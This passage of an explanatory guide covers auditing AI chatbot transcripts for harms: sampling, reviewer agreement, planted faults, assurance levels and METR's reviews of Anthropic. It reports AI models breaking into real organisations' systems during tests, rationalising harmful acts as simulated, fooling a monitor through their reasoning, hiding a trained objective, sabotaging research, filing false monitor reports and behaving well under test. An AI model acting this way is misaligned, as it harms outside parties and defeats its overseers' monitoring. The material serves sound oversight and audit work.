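The margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. With the 500 human labels alone, it would be 4 points, and the company would need about 2,600 labels to get it down to 1.8. The method works even if the scoring model is biased, because the company uses the sample to measure the bias and correct for it. A worse model only makes the margin wider. But the sample has to be random and the human labels have to be right, and checking the labels is a separate task.

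For the dangerous advice, this basic version makes the estimate less precise. Suppose people read 3,000 random transcripts and find three harms, all of which the scoring model flagged, and 150 false alarms. Subtracting the 5% that were false alarms from the automated count of 5.093% gives an estimate of about 0.09%, with a margin of 0.8 points. If the company ignores the scoring model and counts only the three harms, it gets 0.1%, with a 95% range of 0.02% to 0.29%. The scoring model helps only if its mistakes are less common than the harm, and here they are 50 times as common.

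Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight would be about 2%, so the result would be almost the same as counting the three harms. For a rare harm, the scoring model is still useful, mainly for choosing which transcripts people should read.

### Which transcripts people should read

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the share of harms in the sample estimates the share in the whole collection. But readers spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. If the company's staff read 5,500 random transcripts, they would expect to find only five or six harms, and their estimate of the total could easily be off by several hundred.

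A stratified sample uses the scoring model to divide the transcripts into groups, then draws a random sample from each. The groups that probably contain more harms get a larger share of the reading. Here is one way for the company to read 5,500 transcripts:

| Group | Transcripts | Read | Harms found | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, very high score | 2,930 | 1,000 | 239 | 700 |
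| Flagged, lower score | 48,000 | 1,500 | 9 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 949,070 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each estimate in the last column is the number of transcripts in the group multiplied by the share of harms among those read. The total is 988. The margin for the two flagged groups together is about 200. It would have been about 270 if staff had read 2,500 flagged transcripts without dividing them by score.

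The company must weight each transcript by the number it represents, which is about three in the first group and 32 in the second. Dividing the number of harms by the number of transcripts read would give 248 ÷ 5,500, or 4.5%. That is 45 times the true rate, because the staff deliberately read more of the suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic used a weighted sample to study how often its models excused reckless or dishonest acts during training by saying that a website was only simulated. It sampled episodes from families of tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. The behaviour occurred in about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, but in certain computer-use tasks the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late in training. A simple random sample of 3,000 episodes would probably have included one case or none, and would have shown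 little about where the behaviour was concentrated.

Reviewers should also choose some transcripts deliberately rather than at random, such as the longest conversations, those in which the customer suddenly changed tone, or those that two models scored differently. This is often the quickest way to discover a harm that nobody has defined. Suppose a reviewer picks the 100 strangest transcripts and finds a new kind of dangerous advice in 20 of them. The company now knows that this has happened at least 20 times, but it can't say that the overall rate is 20%, or any other figure. Nobody can calculate the chance that she would have picked a given transcript, so nobody can tell how many others it represents.

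The company can still estimate the rate of the new harm afterwards. If all 20 conversations mention a prepayment meter, software can count the transcripts that mention one, and staff can read a random sample of those and another of the rest. They should leave the original 20 out of the sample results. They chose the category because of those cases, so including them would make the harm look more common than it is.

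Some harms are spread across several conversations, so a single transcript is not always the right unit to sample. To find these harms, the company should draw a random sample of customers and read every conversation each of them had. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes the same problem in the records of AI agents.

### Harms the detector did not flag

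The staff read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found no harms. By the rule of three, the harm rate among unflagged transcripts could be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. There are 949,070 unflagged transcripts, so up to about 950 harms could remain, although the true number is 20.

This leaves the company unable to show that its scoring model works well. If the flagged transcripts contain 980 harms and the unflagged ones up to 950, then:

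sensitivity > 980 ÷ (980 + 950), or about 51%

The scoring model's real sensitivity is 98%, but the sample is also consistent with a model that misses almost half of the harms, so the company can't rule out a total close to twice its estimate. If the company read no unflagged transcripts, it would have no lower limit on sensitivity, and the scoring model could have missed any number of harms.

Reading more transcripts helps, but slowly. To show that sensitivity exceeds 90%, staff would need to read about 26,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a harm, which would take one person about six months. Even if only 20 harms remained among the unflagged transcripts, a sample of that size would have a 42% chance of containing at least one, and the company would then need to read more.

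The company should read some very low-scoring transcripts as well as those that scored just below the threshold, where the misses are probably concentrated. A chatbot's dangerous advice may get a very low score when it is calm and politely worded. Suppose 50,000 transcripts fall just below the threshold, and reviewers find no harm in a random 3,000 of them. That band then contains at most about 50 harms, a much better limit than 950, but the sample gives no limit for the other 899,070 unflagged transcripts.

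Harms discovered without the scoring model are a useful check on it. Suppose 50 customers complained about dangerous advice, staff confirmed all 50 complaints, and the scoring model had flagged 40 of these conversations. Its sensitivity to harms that customers complain about is then around 80%. Customers who follow bad advice without realising that it is dangerous don't complain, and the scoring model may miss their conversations more often.

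### Records that were never scanned

All these methods cover only the transcripts in the collection. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in, so waiting for complaints would not have exposed those attacks.

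A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another outside system. According to Anthropic's September account, the first scan never covered this transcript. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an "agentic search", which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the set while gathering material for METR, scanned it, and found the incident. SecurityWeek also describes the missing transcripts as a separate batch.

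The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If the first scan had read the transcript and failed to flag it, reviewing a sample of unflagged transcripts might have revealed the problem. But the transcript was in a set missing from the 141,006 runs, so Anthropic could have read all of them by hand and still missed the fourth incident. Only a comparison with another list of records could have shown that the set was missing. METR did something similar when it traced messages from the Hugging Face attack back to the transcripts it had received. The electricity company could compare its million transcripts with the number of chats its servers recorded. If the servers recorded 1,040,000, it should find out what happened in the other 40,000 before estimating a rate for the year.

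Anthropic then ran the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier, which included tests unrelated to hacking, training episodes and the logs of agents working under other agents. The first stage looked for public IP addresses, web addresses and other signs of internet access, which software can recognise more easily than harm, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). This is a sensible first filter for break-ins over the internet, which usually leave such signs, but it would not work well for a harm that leaves no standard trace, such as a demeaning reply.

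The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, so the result shows only that sensitivity probably exceeds 47%. Even that bound may be too high, because these four may be easier to find than other incidents. They all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them because earlier searches had found them. The four also exclude Mythos 5's attack during UK AISI's test, which Anthropic plans to assess separately.

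The first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people read a random 3,000 of these and found nothing, up to 472,000 could still contain a serious incident, so a random sample of any practical size would provide very little information. It would be more productive to look where the detector is likely to fail.

Anthropic's tests of a different monitor suggest one such place. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded malicious software to a public site while writing in its reasoning that nothing around it was real. The monitor accepted that reasoning and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only what the model had done and seen, it flagged about 50%. Auditors could run a monitor with and without the reasoning on a large collection of transcripts and read those where the two verdicts differ. If they count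 these transcripts and choose at random which ones to read, they can also use the results in their estimate of the overall rate.

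## Checking the reliability of reviewers, scoring models and auditors

The electricity company's estimate of about 970 harms depended on staff who read 2,000 flagged transcripts and found 38 real harms. If they had also mistaken just 1% of the harmless transcripts for harmful ones, they would have reported 58, and the estimate would have risen to almost 1,500. The corrections for a scoring model's errors would not have helped, because they treat the human labels as the truth. The company therefore has to check its readers as well as its software. (Its figures are still invented.)

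### From the codebook to the evidence log

Readers need a codebook, which is a written guide to what they should count. An entry for the chatbot's lectures on budgeting might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | The chatbot comments on how a customer manages money when the customer asked for a service |
| Counts | A customer asks for a payment plan, and the chatbot suggests fewer takeaways |
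| Does not count | Budgeting advice that the customer asked for, or a question about income that the application form requires |
| Hard case | The chatbot adds a link to a debt charity without comment. This does not count, unless it makes the customer contact the charity first |
| Unit | The whole conversation, counted once |

Most readers will accept the definition but disagree about how it applies to the debt charity, so the codebook should record a ruling on every hard case they meet.

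In a training round, all the readers label the same 50 transcripts separately and compare their answers. They clarify the codebook where their answers differ, then try again with 50 new transcripts. This can take many rounds, and Mock and colleagues' clinicians went through 11. The practice transcripts shouldn't count towards the results, because the readers have already discussed the answers. If the codebook changes later, someone has to relabel the affected transcripts.

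Two readers then label each transcript without seeing each other's labels or the scoring model's. If there isn't time to read everything twice, the second reader can label every transcript the first marked harmful, plus a random sample of the rest to catch misses.

A third person, the adjudicator, settles the readers' disagreements. She should read the transcript before looking at either label, then record her decision and her reason. She should also read some transcripts that the readers agreed on, since a badly written rule can lead both of them to the same mistake.

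By this stage a finding has usually emerged, such as "the chatbot lectures customers who are behind on their bills". Someone who didn't propose it should look for cases that contradict it: customers who were behind and got no lecture, and customers who were up to date and got one. Suppose she finds that several customers with perfect payment records were told to save more when they asked for a payment plan for a new heat pump. The words "payment plan" may then be triggering the lecture, whether or not the customer owes anything, and the company would need a different fix. An auditor who collected only confirming cases could have hundreds of them and still be wrong about the cause.

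Finally, a log should link each conclusion to the transcripts behind it, the readers' original labels, the adjudicator's reasons and the codebook version they used. A colleague can test the log by picking a conclusion and looking for its evidence. She should also check what happened to a few transcripts that a reader marked harmful, which could reveal evidence that somebody quietly dropped.

### Tired and distressed readers

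People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, and tiredness probably makes this worse. A reviewer who has seen 300 harmless conversations in a row expects the next one to be harmless. The company can mix known harmful transcripts into her queue and count how many she catches, as long as it leaves them out of the audit's results. It can also have her relabel 30 transcripts a week later and see whether her labels change.

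The order in which a reviewer reads transcripts also matters. If she reads the old chatbot's transcripts in the morning and the new one's in the afternoon, she may miss more harms in the afternoon, which would make the new chatbot look safer. Shuffling the transcripts prevents this and takes little effort.

Reading about abuse or self-harm for hours can hurt reviewers. It can also change how they label transcripts, because something that shocked them on Monday may seem ordinary by Friday. Employers should tell reviewers what the material contains before they accept the work, limit the hours they spend on it each day, and offer counselling. Reviewers should be able to switch to other transcripts without giving a reason or losing pay. The schedule has to allow for these measures, because reviewers with a daily quota will skip their breaks.

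### Why 99% agreement can be poor

Suppose two readers label 1,000 transcripts. They agree that 5 are harmful and 985 are harmless, and each flags 5 others that the other reader passes. They agree on 99% of the transcripts. But someone who marked every transcript harmless without reading any would also agree with either reader 99% of the time, because each reader flagged only 10.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

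kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two readers would agree if each flagged as many transcripts as they actually did, but chose them at random. Each reader flagged 1% of the transcripts, so the probability that both would flag a given transcript is 0.01 × 0.01, and the probability that both would pass it is 0.99 × 0.99. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 0.9802.

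kappa = (0.99 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) = 0.0098 ÷ 0.0198 ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The colleague who opened nothing would score 0.

Kappa depends on how common the harm is, even if the readers stay the same. Two readers who each catch 90% of harms, wrongly flag 1% of harmless transcripts and make their mistakes independently would have a kappa of about 0.80 on a set that is half harmful, but 0.42 on a set that is 1% harmful. Readers who reach a high kappa on a balanced practice set may therefore not reach it on real transcripts. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few harms. If the readers in the first example had agreed that two of the ten disputed transcripts were harmful, and split evenly on the other eight, their kappa would have been 0.63.

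Auditors should therefore report agreement on the harmful cases separately:

agreement on harmful cases = (2 × cases both call harmful) ÷ (first reader's flags + second reader's flags)

Here it is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The same calculation for harmless cases gives 99.5%, and harmless cases account for almost all of the overall 99%.

When two readers each flag ten harms and only five of the flags match (50% agreement), the number of harms is uncertain. There are five if all ten disputed flags are false alarms, but at least 15 if all ten are real, and probably some that both readers missed. The first reader caught only half of the harms that the second one flagged. If she catches half of all harms, her ten flags imply a total of about 20. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping in the same way. Even 20 would be too low if some harms are hard for everybody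 to see.

### When to keep a disagreement

The adjudicator should first find out why the readers disagreed. If one of them overlooked a message, she can correct the label. If the codebook was unclear, she can clarify it and have the affected transcripts relabelled. But sometimes both readers understand the transcript and the codebook and still disagree about whether the customer was demeaned, because their experiences or professional priorities differ. That disagreement is itself a finding, and a casting vote would hide it. The company should keep both labels and report, for example, that 2% of conversations were judged demeaning by every group of readers and 5% by at least one group.

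Some decisions, such as whether to release a new version, still need a single figure. The auditors' rule for disagreement, written before the audit, can specify which figure to use. For a severe harm, it should probably be the higher one.

Auditors should always calculate agreement from the labels readers assigned before discussing them. If readers talk until they agree, their final labels will match perfectly, but a junior reader may have given way to a senior one.

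### Checking a scoring model

Auditors check a scoring model by comparing its labels with a reference set of cases that people have labelled carefully. A random sample would contain too few harms, so the company should add confirmed harms, including rare ones. It should also add harmless cases that look bad, such as a chatbot warning a customer against a dangerous tip that the customer has just quoted. Because the set doesn't reflect how often these cases occur in real use, the auditors should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate.

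Whoever writes the scoring model's instructions should also hold back part of the reference set while writing them. If they keep adjusting the instructions until the model gets every case right, its score on those cases will overstate its accuracy on new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues took a similar precaution with AuditBench, tuning their auditing tools on only 12 of the 56 models.

Good average results can hide a failure in one group. Suppose the reference set has 200 harmful conversations and the scoring model catches 180 of them, or 90%. It catches 171 of the 180 with fluent English speakers but only nine of the 20 with people writing in a second language, a sensitivity of 45%. With just 20 cases, the true sensitivity for that group could be from about 23% to 68%, so the company should collect more harmful conversations with second-language writers before it relies on the model's counts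 for these customers.

The company can also change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. It can add typing errors to the customer's messages, or reorder or reword the criteria in the instructions. If the scoring model compares two replies, the company can swap their order. Suppose it adds typing errors to 300 conversations and 24 verdicts change. Some verdicts change even when the input doesn't, so the company also scores the original conversations twice and finds six changes. Typing errors therefore affect the model's verdicts. If 20 of the 24 changes are from "harmful" to "harmless", the model is probably missing harms to customers who type badly.

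The opposite test is just as useful. Removing only the lecture from a conversation should change the verdict. If it doesn't, the model may be reacting to the topic of debt.

These results apply only to the version of the model the company tested. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should use a dated version where one is available and record it along with the full instructions and settings. After any change to the model or the instructions, it should run the old and new setups on the same reference set and recent transcripts and compare the results case by case, because two versions can each catch 180 of 200 harms and miss a different 20. Providers also retire old versions, so the company needs to make the comparison while it can still run both.

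### Planted faults

A reference set tests one part of an audit. To test the whole audit, someone can plant a fault, which means inserting a known failure to see whether the audit finds it. In a blind auditing exercise, one team plants the fault and a second team audits the system without knowing what the fault is. The electricity company's engineers could alter 20 test copies of the chatbot, each in a different way. One copy might quote last year's tariff, and another might tell ventilator users that they don't need backup power. No real customer should be able to reach these copies.

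Suppose the auditors find all 20 faults. If their true detection rate is d, the chance of this result is d²⁰. As with the rule of three, setting that to 5% gives the limit:

d = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

Because the auditors found all 20 faults, they can say with 95% confidence that they find more than about 86% of such faults. If they had missed one, that figure would have been about 78%. To show a rate above 95% with the same confidence, they would have to find 59 out of 59.

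The 86% applies only to faults like those planted, and small differences in the planting method can matter a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same hidden behaviours into models using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the auditor agent found the behaviour 83% to 87% of the time in the models trained on documents. In the models trained on conversations, the same tool was only modestly better than ordinary chat, and most of that advantage disappeared when the models were also trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which group real faults resemble more.

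The planting team also has to check that the fault is there. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 scenarios on each model to confirm that it showed the planted behaviour. Without such a check, an auditor who correctly reports that nothing is wrong could be scored as having missed a fault.

An exercise also needs some clean systems, because an auditor who accuses every system will find every planted fault. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. Someone labelling the five models at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the sample is tiny, and one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor.

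### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

A blind exercise at Anthropic in 2025 compared teams with different access to the same model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are AI models that score a chatbot's responses during training. The group wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and trained the model on them. The group then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reasons. The model also acted on the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective.

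Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the 52 preferences.

| Team | Access | Work until the key discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's weights, its training data and tools for examining its internal activity | 1.5 hours by one person | Succeeded |
| 2 | The same | 31 hours of researchers' time | Succeeded |
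| 3 | The weights and training data, without the main internal tool | 10 hours of researchers' time | Succeeded |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 hours of researchers' time | Failed |

All three successful teams found the planted documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million items in one set of training data. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, such as when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, it could not rule out simpler explanations, such as direct training in each odd behaviour.

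The result suggests that access to training data is very valuable, and most outside auditors don't have it. It is hard to say how valuable, because the data contained the answer in writing. A real fault might develop gradually during training without any document that describes it, in which case searching the data would help much less. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the teams differed in size and background.

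Individual auditors made a large difference too. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, but a researcher in New York found the documents before most colleagues in California had woken up, so the organisers split the team to let the others continue. Even with good access, three successes out of three are consistent with a success rate as low as 37%, and all three involved the same fault.

### Auditing Sabotage Bench

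Auditing Sabotage Bench, released in 2026, tests whether auditors can tell sabotaged research from honest research. It pairs the code for nine machine-learning studies with altered versions that reverse or erase a key finding. One study had shown that a model's preference for owls can pass to another model through lists of numbers. The sabotaged version used different animals and a tenth of the training examples, and the effect disappeared.

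Auditors received a paper and its code, with a 50% chance of sabotage. They estimated how likely sabotage was and listed up to five fixes in order of confidence. The benchmark reports two main measures:

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.
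- **The top-1 fix rate** is the share of sabotaged projects in which the auditor's first proposed fix addresses the actual sabotage.

The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it ranked about one in four pairs of sabotaged and unsabotaged projects the wrong way round. Its first fix was right 42% of the time (the top-1 fix rate), and with all five fixes counted, it found 53% of the sabotage. People using AI tools had an AUROC of 0.68 and a top-1 fix rate of 38%. They had only two hours per project, relied heavily on AI, and started with an audit by GPT-5.2, so their results don't show what people can do on their own.

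AUROC measures only ranking. An auditor who gave every honest project an 80% chance of sabotage and every sabotaged one 90% would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but would flag every project as sabotaged. In practice, real research code contains odd choices that look suspicious, and most auditors gave most projects a probability above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often gave a probability below 50% even when it proposed the correct fix. Auditors should therefore also report how many clean systems they would have flagged.

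Detection also depended on the type of sabotage. Gemini almost always found errors in the code's logic within five guesses, but no auditor reached 20% on four of the sabotaged designs. The hardest kind to detect left out any mention of a crucial choice, so the auditor had to notice the omission. The same auditors would have looked excellent on a test that planted only simple bugs. The benchmark is small, and current auditors may do better because newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

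### Checking the audit firm

Good reviewers and tools are not enough if the audit firm has a reason to overlook what they find. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets rules for firms that certify AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, lists requirements from both standards.

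Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including one year with AI systems, as well as at least 24 hours of audit training and recent supervised practice. The firm must periodically watch its auditors at work and review their reports. These checks show whether an auditor follows the procedure, but an observer will notice a missed fault only if she already knows about it. Planting faults would be a better test of whether auditors find them.

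To protect its independence, the firm may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not do their internal audits either, even under another name such as "assessment". If a client withholds confidential records and the firm can't audit properly without them, the audit can't take place until the client grants access.

The standards also bar anyone who carried out the audit from deciding on the initial certificate, and they require whoever reviews the report to have the same AI experience as the auditors. For each failure, the report must cite a specific requirement and the evidence that it wasn't met. If the client and the auditors can't agree about a finding, the firm must record the disagreement.

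A certificate under these rules covers the client's management system and must state that it does not authorise product labelling. The electricity company could be certified even if its chatbot still lectured customers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that such audits check whether processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are building. They point to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, for outsiders who test the AI systems themselves.

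Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors ask developers to explain selected pieces of work without AI assistance, and that work stop if they can't. An audit firm could question its own staff in the same way. A senior colleague would pick one conclusion from the file and ask the auditor responsible to explain the evidence for it, which should expose anyone who approved an AI draft without reading it. Expecting such questions might also make auditors more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

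Financial auditors face stricter firm-wide rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, adopted a quality-control standard, QC 1000. It requires firms to set quality objectives and establish key processes for meeting them, with a focus on accountability and continuous improvement (PCAOB, 2024). From 15 December 2026, when the standard takes effect, firms will have to evaluate their quality-control systems every year. Separate US rules require an experienced reviewer from outside the audit team to examine the team's main judgements before the firm issues its report.

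None of this applies to AI audits, but one rule would be well worth copying. QC 1000 requires a firm that finds a serious flaw in one audit to consider whether its other audits have the same flaw. Amendments described by PCAOB (2026), which still need approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, would limit this requirement to flaws that could make a conclusion wrong or leave it without enough evidence. Many AI audits may rely on the same scoring model. If a planted fault shows that the model misses polite but dangerous advice, the firm should reopen every earlier audit in which the model found no such advice.

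## Stating the result and monitoring the system afterwards

A firm can reopen an earlier audit only if it knows what the audit concluded and which version of the system the conclusion was about. The wording of the conclusion therefore matters long after the audit ends.

### Wording a conclusion

Suppose the electricity company's press office drafts this sentence about the ventilator test. (The company's figures are still invented.)

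> An independent audit has confirmed that our chatbot is safe for vulnerable customers.

The auditors tested one failure, in one kind of conversation, on one version of the chatbot. But "safe" covers every harm, "vulnerable customers" includes people in debt as well as people on ventilators, and the company will still call the product "our chatbot" after three more updates. A defensible statement is much longer:

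> Between 2 and 13 November 2026 we tested version 4.2 of the chatbot, with the instructions and tools then in use with customers. An auditor agent held 500 text conversations in English in which a customer mentioned a home ventilator and a planned power cut. A scoring model found no reply that told the customer not to prepare for the power cut. People read 120 of the conversations, chosen at random, and also found none. If the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones, we can say with 95% confidence, from the human reading alone, that this failure occurs in fewer than 2.5% of such conversations. If the scoring model missed nothing in the other 380, that limit falls to 0.6%. We did not test phone calls, other languages, other medical equipment, or customers who describe a ventilator without using the word.

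Both bounds come from the rule of three. A reader who distrusts the scoring model can use the higher bound, which does not depend on that model. The last sentence may be the most useful to the company, because the manager of its phone line learns that nobody has tested her service.

Press offices will not print all of this, so the auditors should write the short version themselves: "In 500 test conversations about planned power cuts, version 4.2 never told a ventilator user not to prepare. We did not test for any other harm."

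Auditors sometimes can't publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

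The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants call the confidence that an independent examination provides "assurance", and international standards distinguish two levels of it. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, auditors collect enough evidence to state an opinion positively: "In our opinion, the controls worked effectively in all material respects." For limited assurance, they do less, often little more than asking questions and looking for oddities in the figures, and they state the conclusion negatively: "Nothing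 has come to our attention that causes us to believe the controls failed."

Readers can easily mistake the negative form for the positive one. Nothing may have come to the auditors' attention because all they did was interview managers for two days. For the chatbot, limited assurance might involve interviews, the company's written policies and a year of complaint figures. For reasonable assurance, the auditors would also run their own tests, read samples of transcripts, check that the records were complete and plant faults.

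Reasonable assurance is also much easier to give about some claims than others. An auditor can check the claim "Every conversation in October passed through the safety filter" against the server logs. "The chatbot rarely harms customers" is harder to verify because it depends on a definition of harm, a way to detect it and a forecast of what customers will type next month. An audit report could offer reasonable assurance on the first claim and limited assurance on the second, as long as it states the two separately.

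### The audit-risk model

Financial auditors plan their work with a simple model of how they might go wrong:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious problem arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's safeguards fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors then miss it.

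Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chatbot like the electricity company's would give dangerous advice more often than the company accepts, a 40% chance that the company's filter and staff would fail to bring the rate down, and a 30% chance that the auditors would miss the problem. The audit risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. The auditors can't change the first two factors, so if they want an audit risk of no more than 5%, they have to cut the third, detection risk, to 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%, by testing more or better.

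The 6% is the chance, before the audit starts, that the chatbot has the problem and the auditors miss it. After a clean report, the chance that it has the problem is about 7%, or 6 in 86, because the report rules out the 14% of cases in which the auditors would have found it.

Even in finance, auditors usually rate these factors as high, medium or low instead of giving them numbers. AI auditors have less evidence for rating them. A supermarket's auditor can use decades of earlier audits to estimate how often stock figures are wrong, but last year's chatbots are a poor guide to the inherent risk of a new one. Planted faults provide some evidence about detection risk, though only for faults like those planted. In AuditBench, the auditor agent that could only chat with its targets missed about 63% of the hidden behaviours. With that detection risk, the electricity company's audit risk would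 be about 13%.

The factors may also share a cause. Suppose the company's filter and the auditors' scoring model are both built on the same AI model, which misses dangerous advice when it is politely worded. Any such advice that gets past the filter will then get past the auditors too. Detection risk for these failures is close to 100%, and the audit risk is about 20%. The formula holds only if the auditors estimate detection risk for the problems that the controls let through, rather than for problems in general. A target that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test causes a similar problem, because it may mislead both the company's testers and the auditors.

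### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims about what the models can do (for example, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities), what they are inclined to do, and the safeguards that would limit the damage. The evidence includes test results, past incidents and a description of how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company.

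In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

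In terms of the audit-risk model, this is a judgement that inherent risk was low, combined with doubts about control and detection. The conclusion could soon be out of date, because if the next model is much more capable, the main reason for agreeing will no longer apply and only the reasons METR found weak will remain.

METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains examples that the company withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Redactions can mislead readers even when there is a good reason for them, so auditors who have seen both versions should say whether the withheld material makes them more or less confident in the system, as METR did here.

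Jurkovic and colleagues state the limits of their review at the top. They worked only from Anthropic's report and call the review "relatively lightweight". They checked the report's argument, and that is closer to limited assurance than to a full audit of the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented.

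In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about another part of the document. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reporting only that the risk was low would have left out the possible threshold crossing.

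In an earlier review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The absence of major incidents is evidence from monitoring, with the usual limits of a clean result.

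### Monitoring real use

An audit describes a system at one point in time, and both the system and its users change afterwards. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating audits after release as a statistical problem. Auditors set a limit for the system, such as a maximum harm rate, and keep estimating the risk that the system has broken it.

Suppose the electricity company decides that its chatbot may lecture customers in no more than 4% of payment conversations. In March, staff read a random 400 of these conversations and find 14 lectures, or 3.5%. The 95% range runs from about 2% to 6%, so the company can't tell whether the chatbot is within the limit. The company should decide beforehand what to do in this situation. It could wait for next month's sample if the problem is lecturing, but if the problem is dangerous advice, it should act as if the chatbot had broken the limit until staff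 have read enough further conversations to show otherwise.

Human review of random samples is slow, but it can reveal harms that no detector was built to find. Automated alerts are faster, because a scoring model can check every conversation and warn staff when the rate of flags changes. Many of these warnings will have innocent causes. Suppose lectures occur only in payment conversations, which rise from 20% of the total in summer to 30% in January. The overall rate of lectures then rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, although the chatbot behaves as before. Setting a separate alert for each type of conversation avoids this false alarm. An update to the scoring model can also shift the rate, so staff should rule that out first.

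Users and staff notice things that neither method catches. Only customers who are still in the chat can use a "report this reply" button, so the company also needs a phone number and a way for people to report what happened to a relative. The employees who take over failed chats probably hear about problems first. They need to be able to report them to someone other than their line manager and to hear what happened next, or they will stop reporting. These reports show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often.

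Auditors should turn each confirmed incident into a test. When a customer reports that the chatbot told her to reset the meter by hand, they can add the conversation to the reference set, write several seed instructions based on it, and run them on every later version. They should withhold some of these instructions from the developers, who may otherwise fix only the chatbot's response to the reported wording and leave the underlying fault in place.

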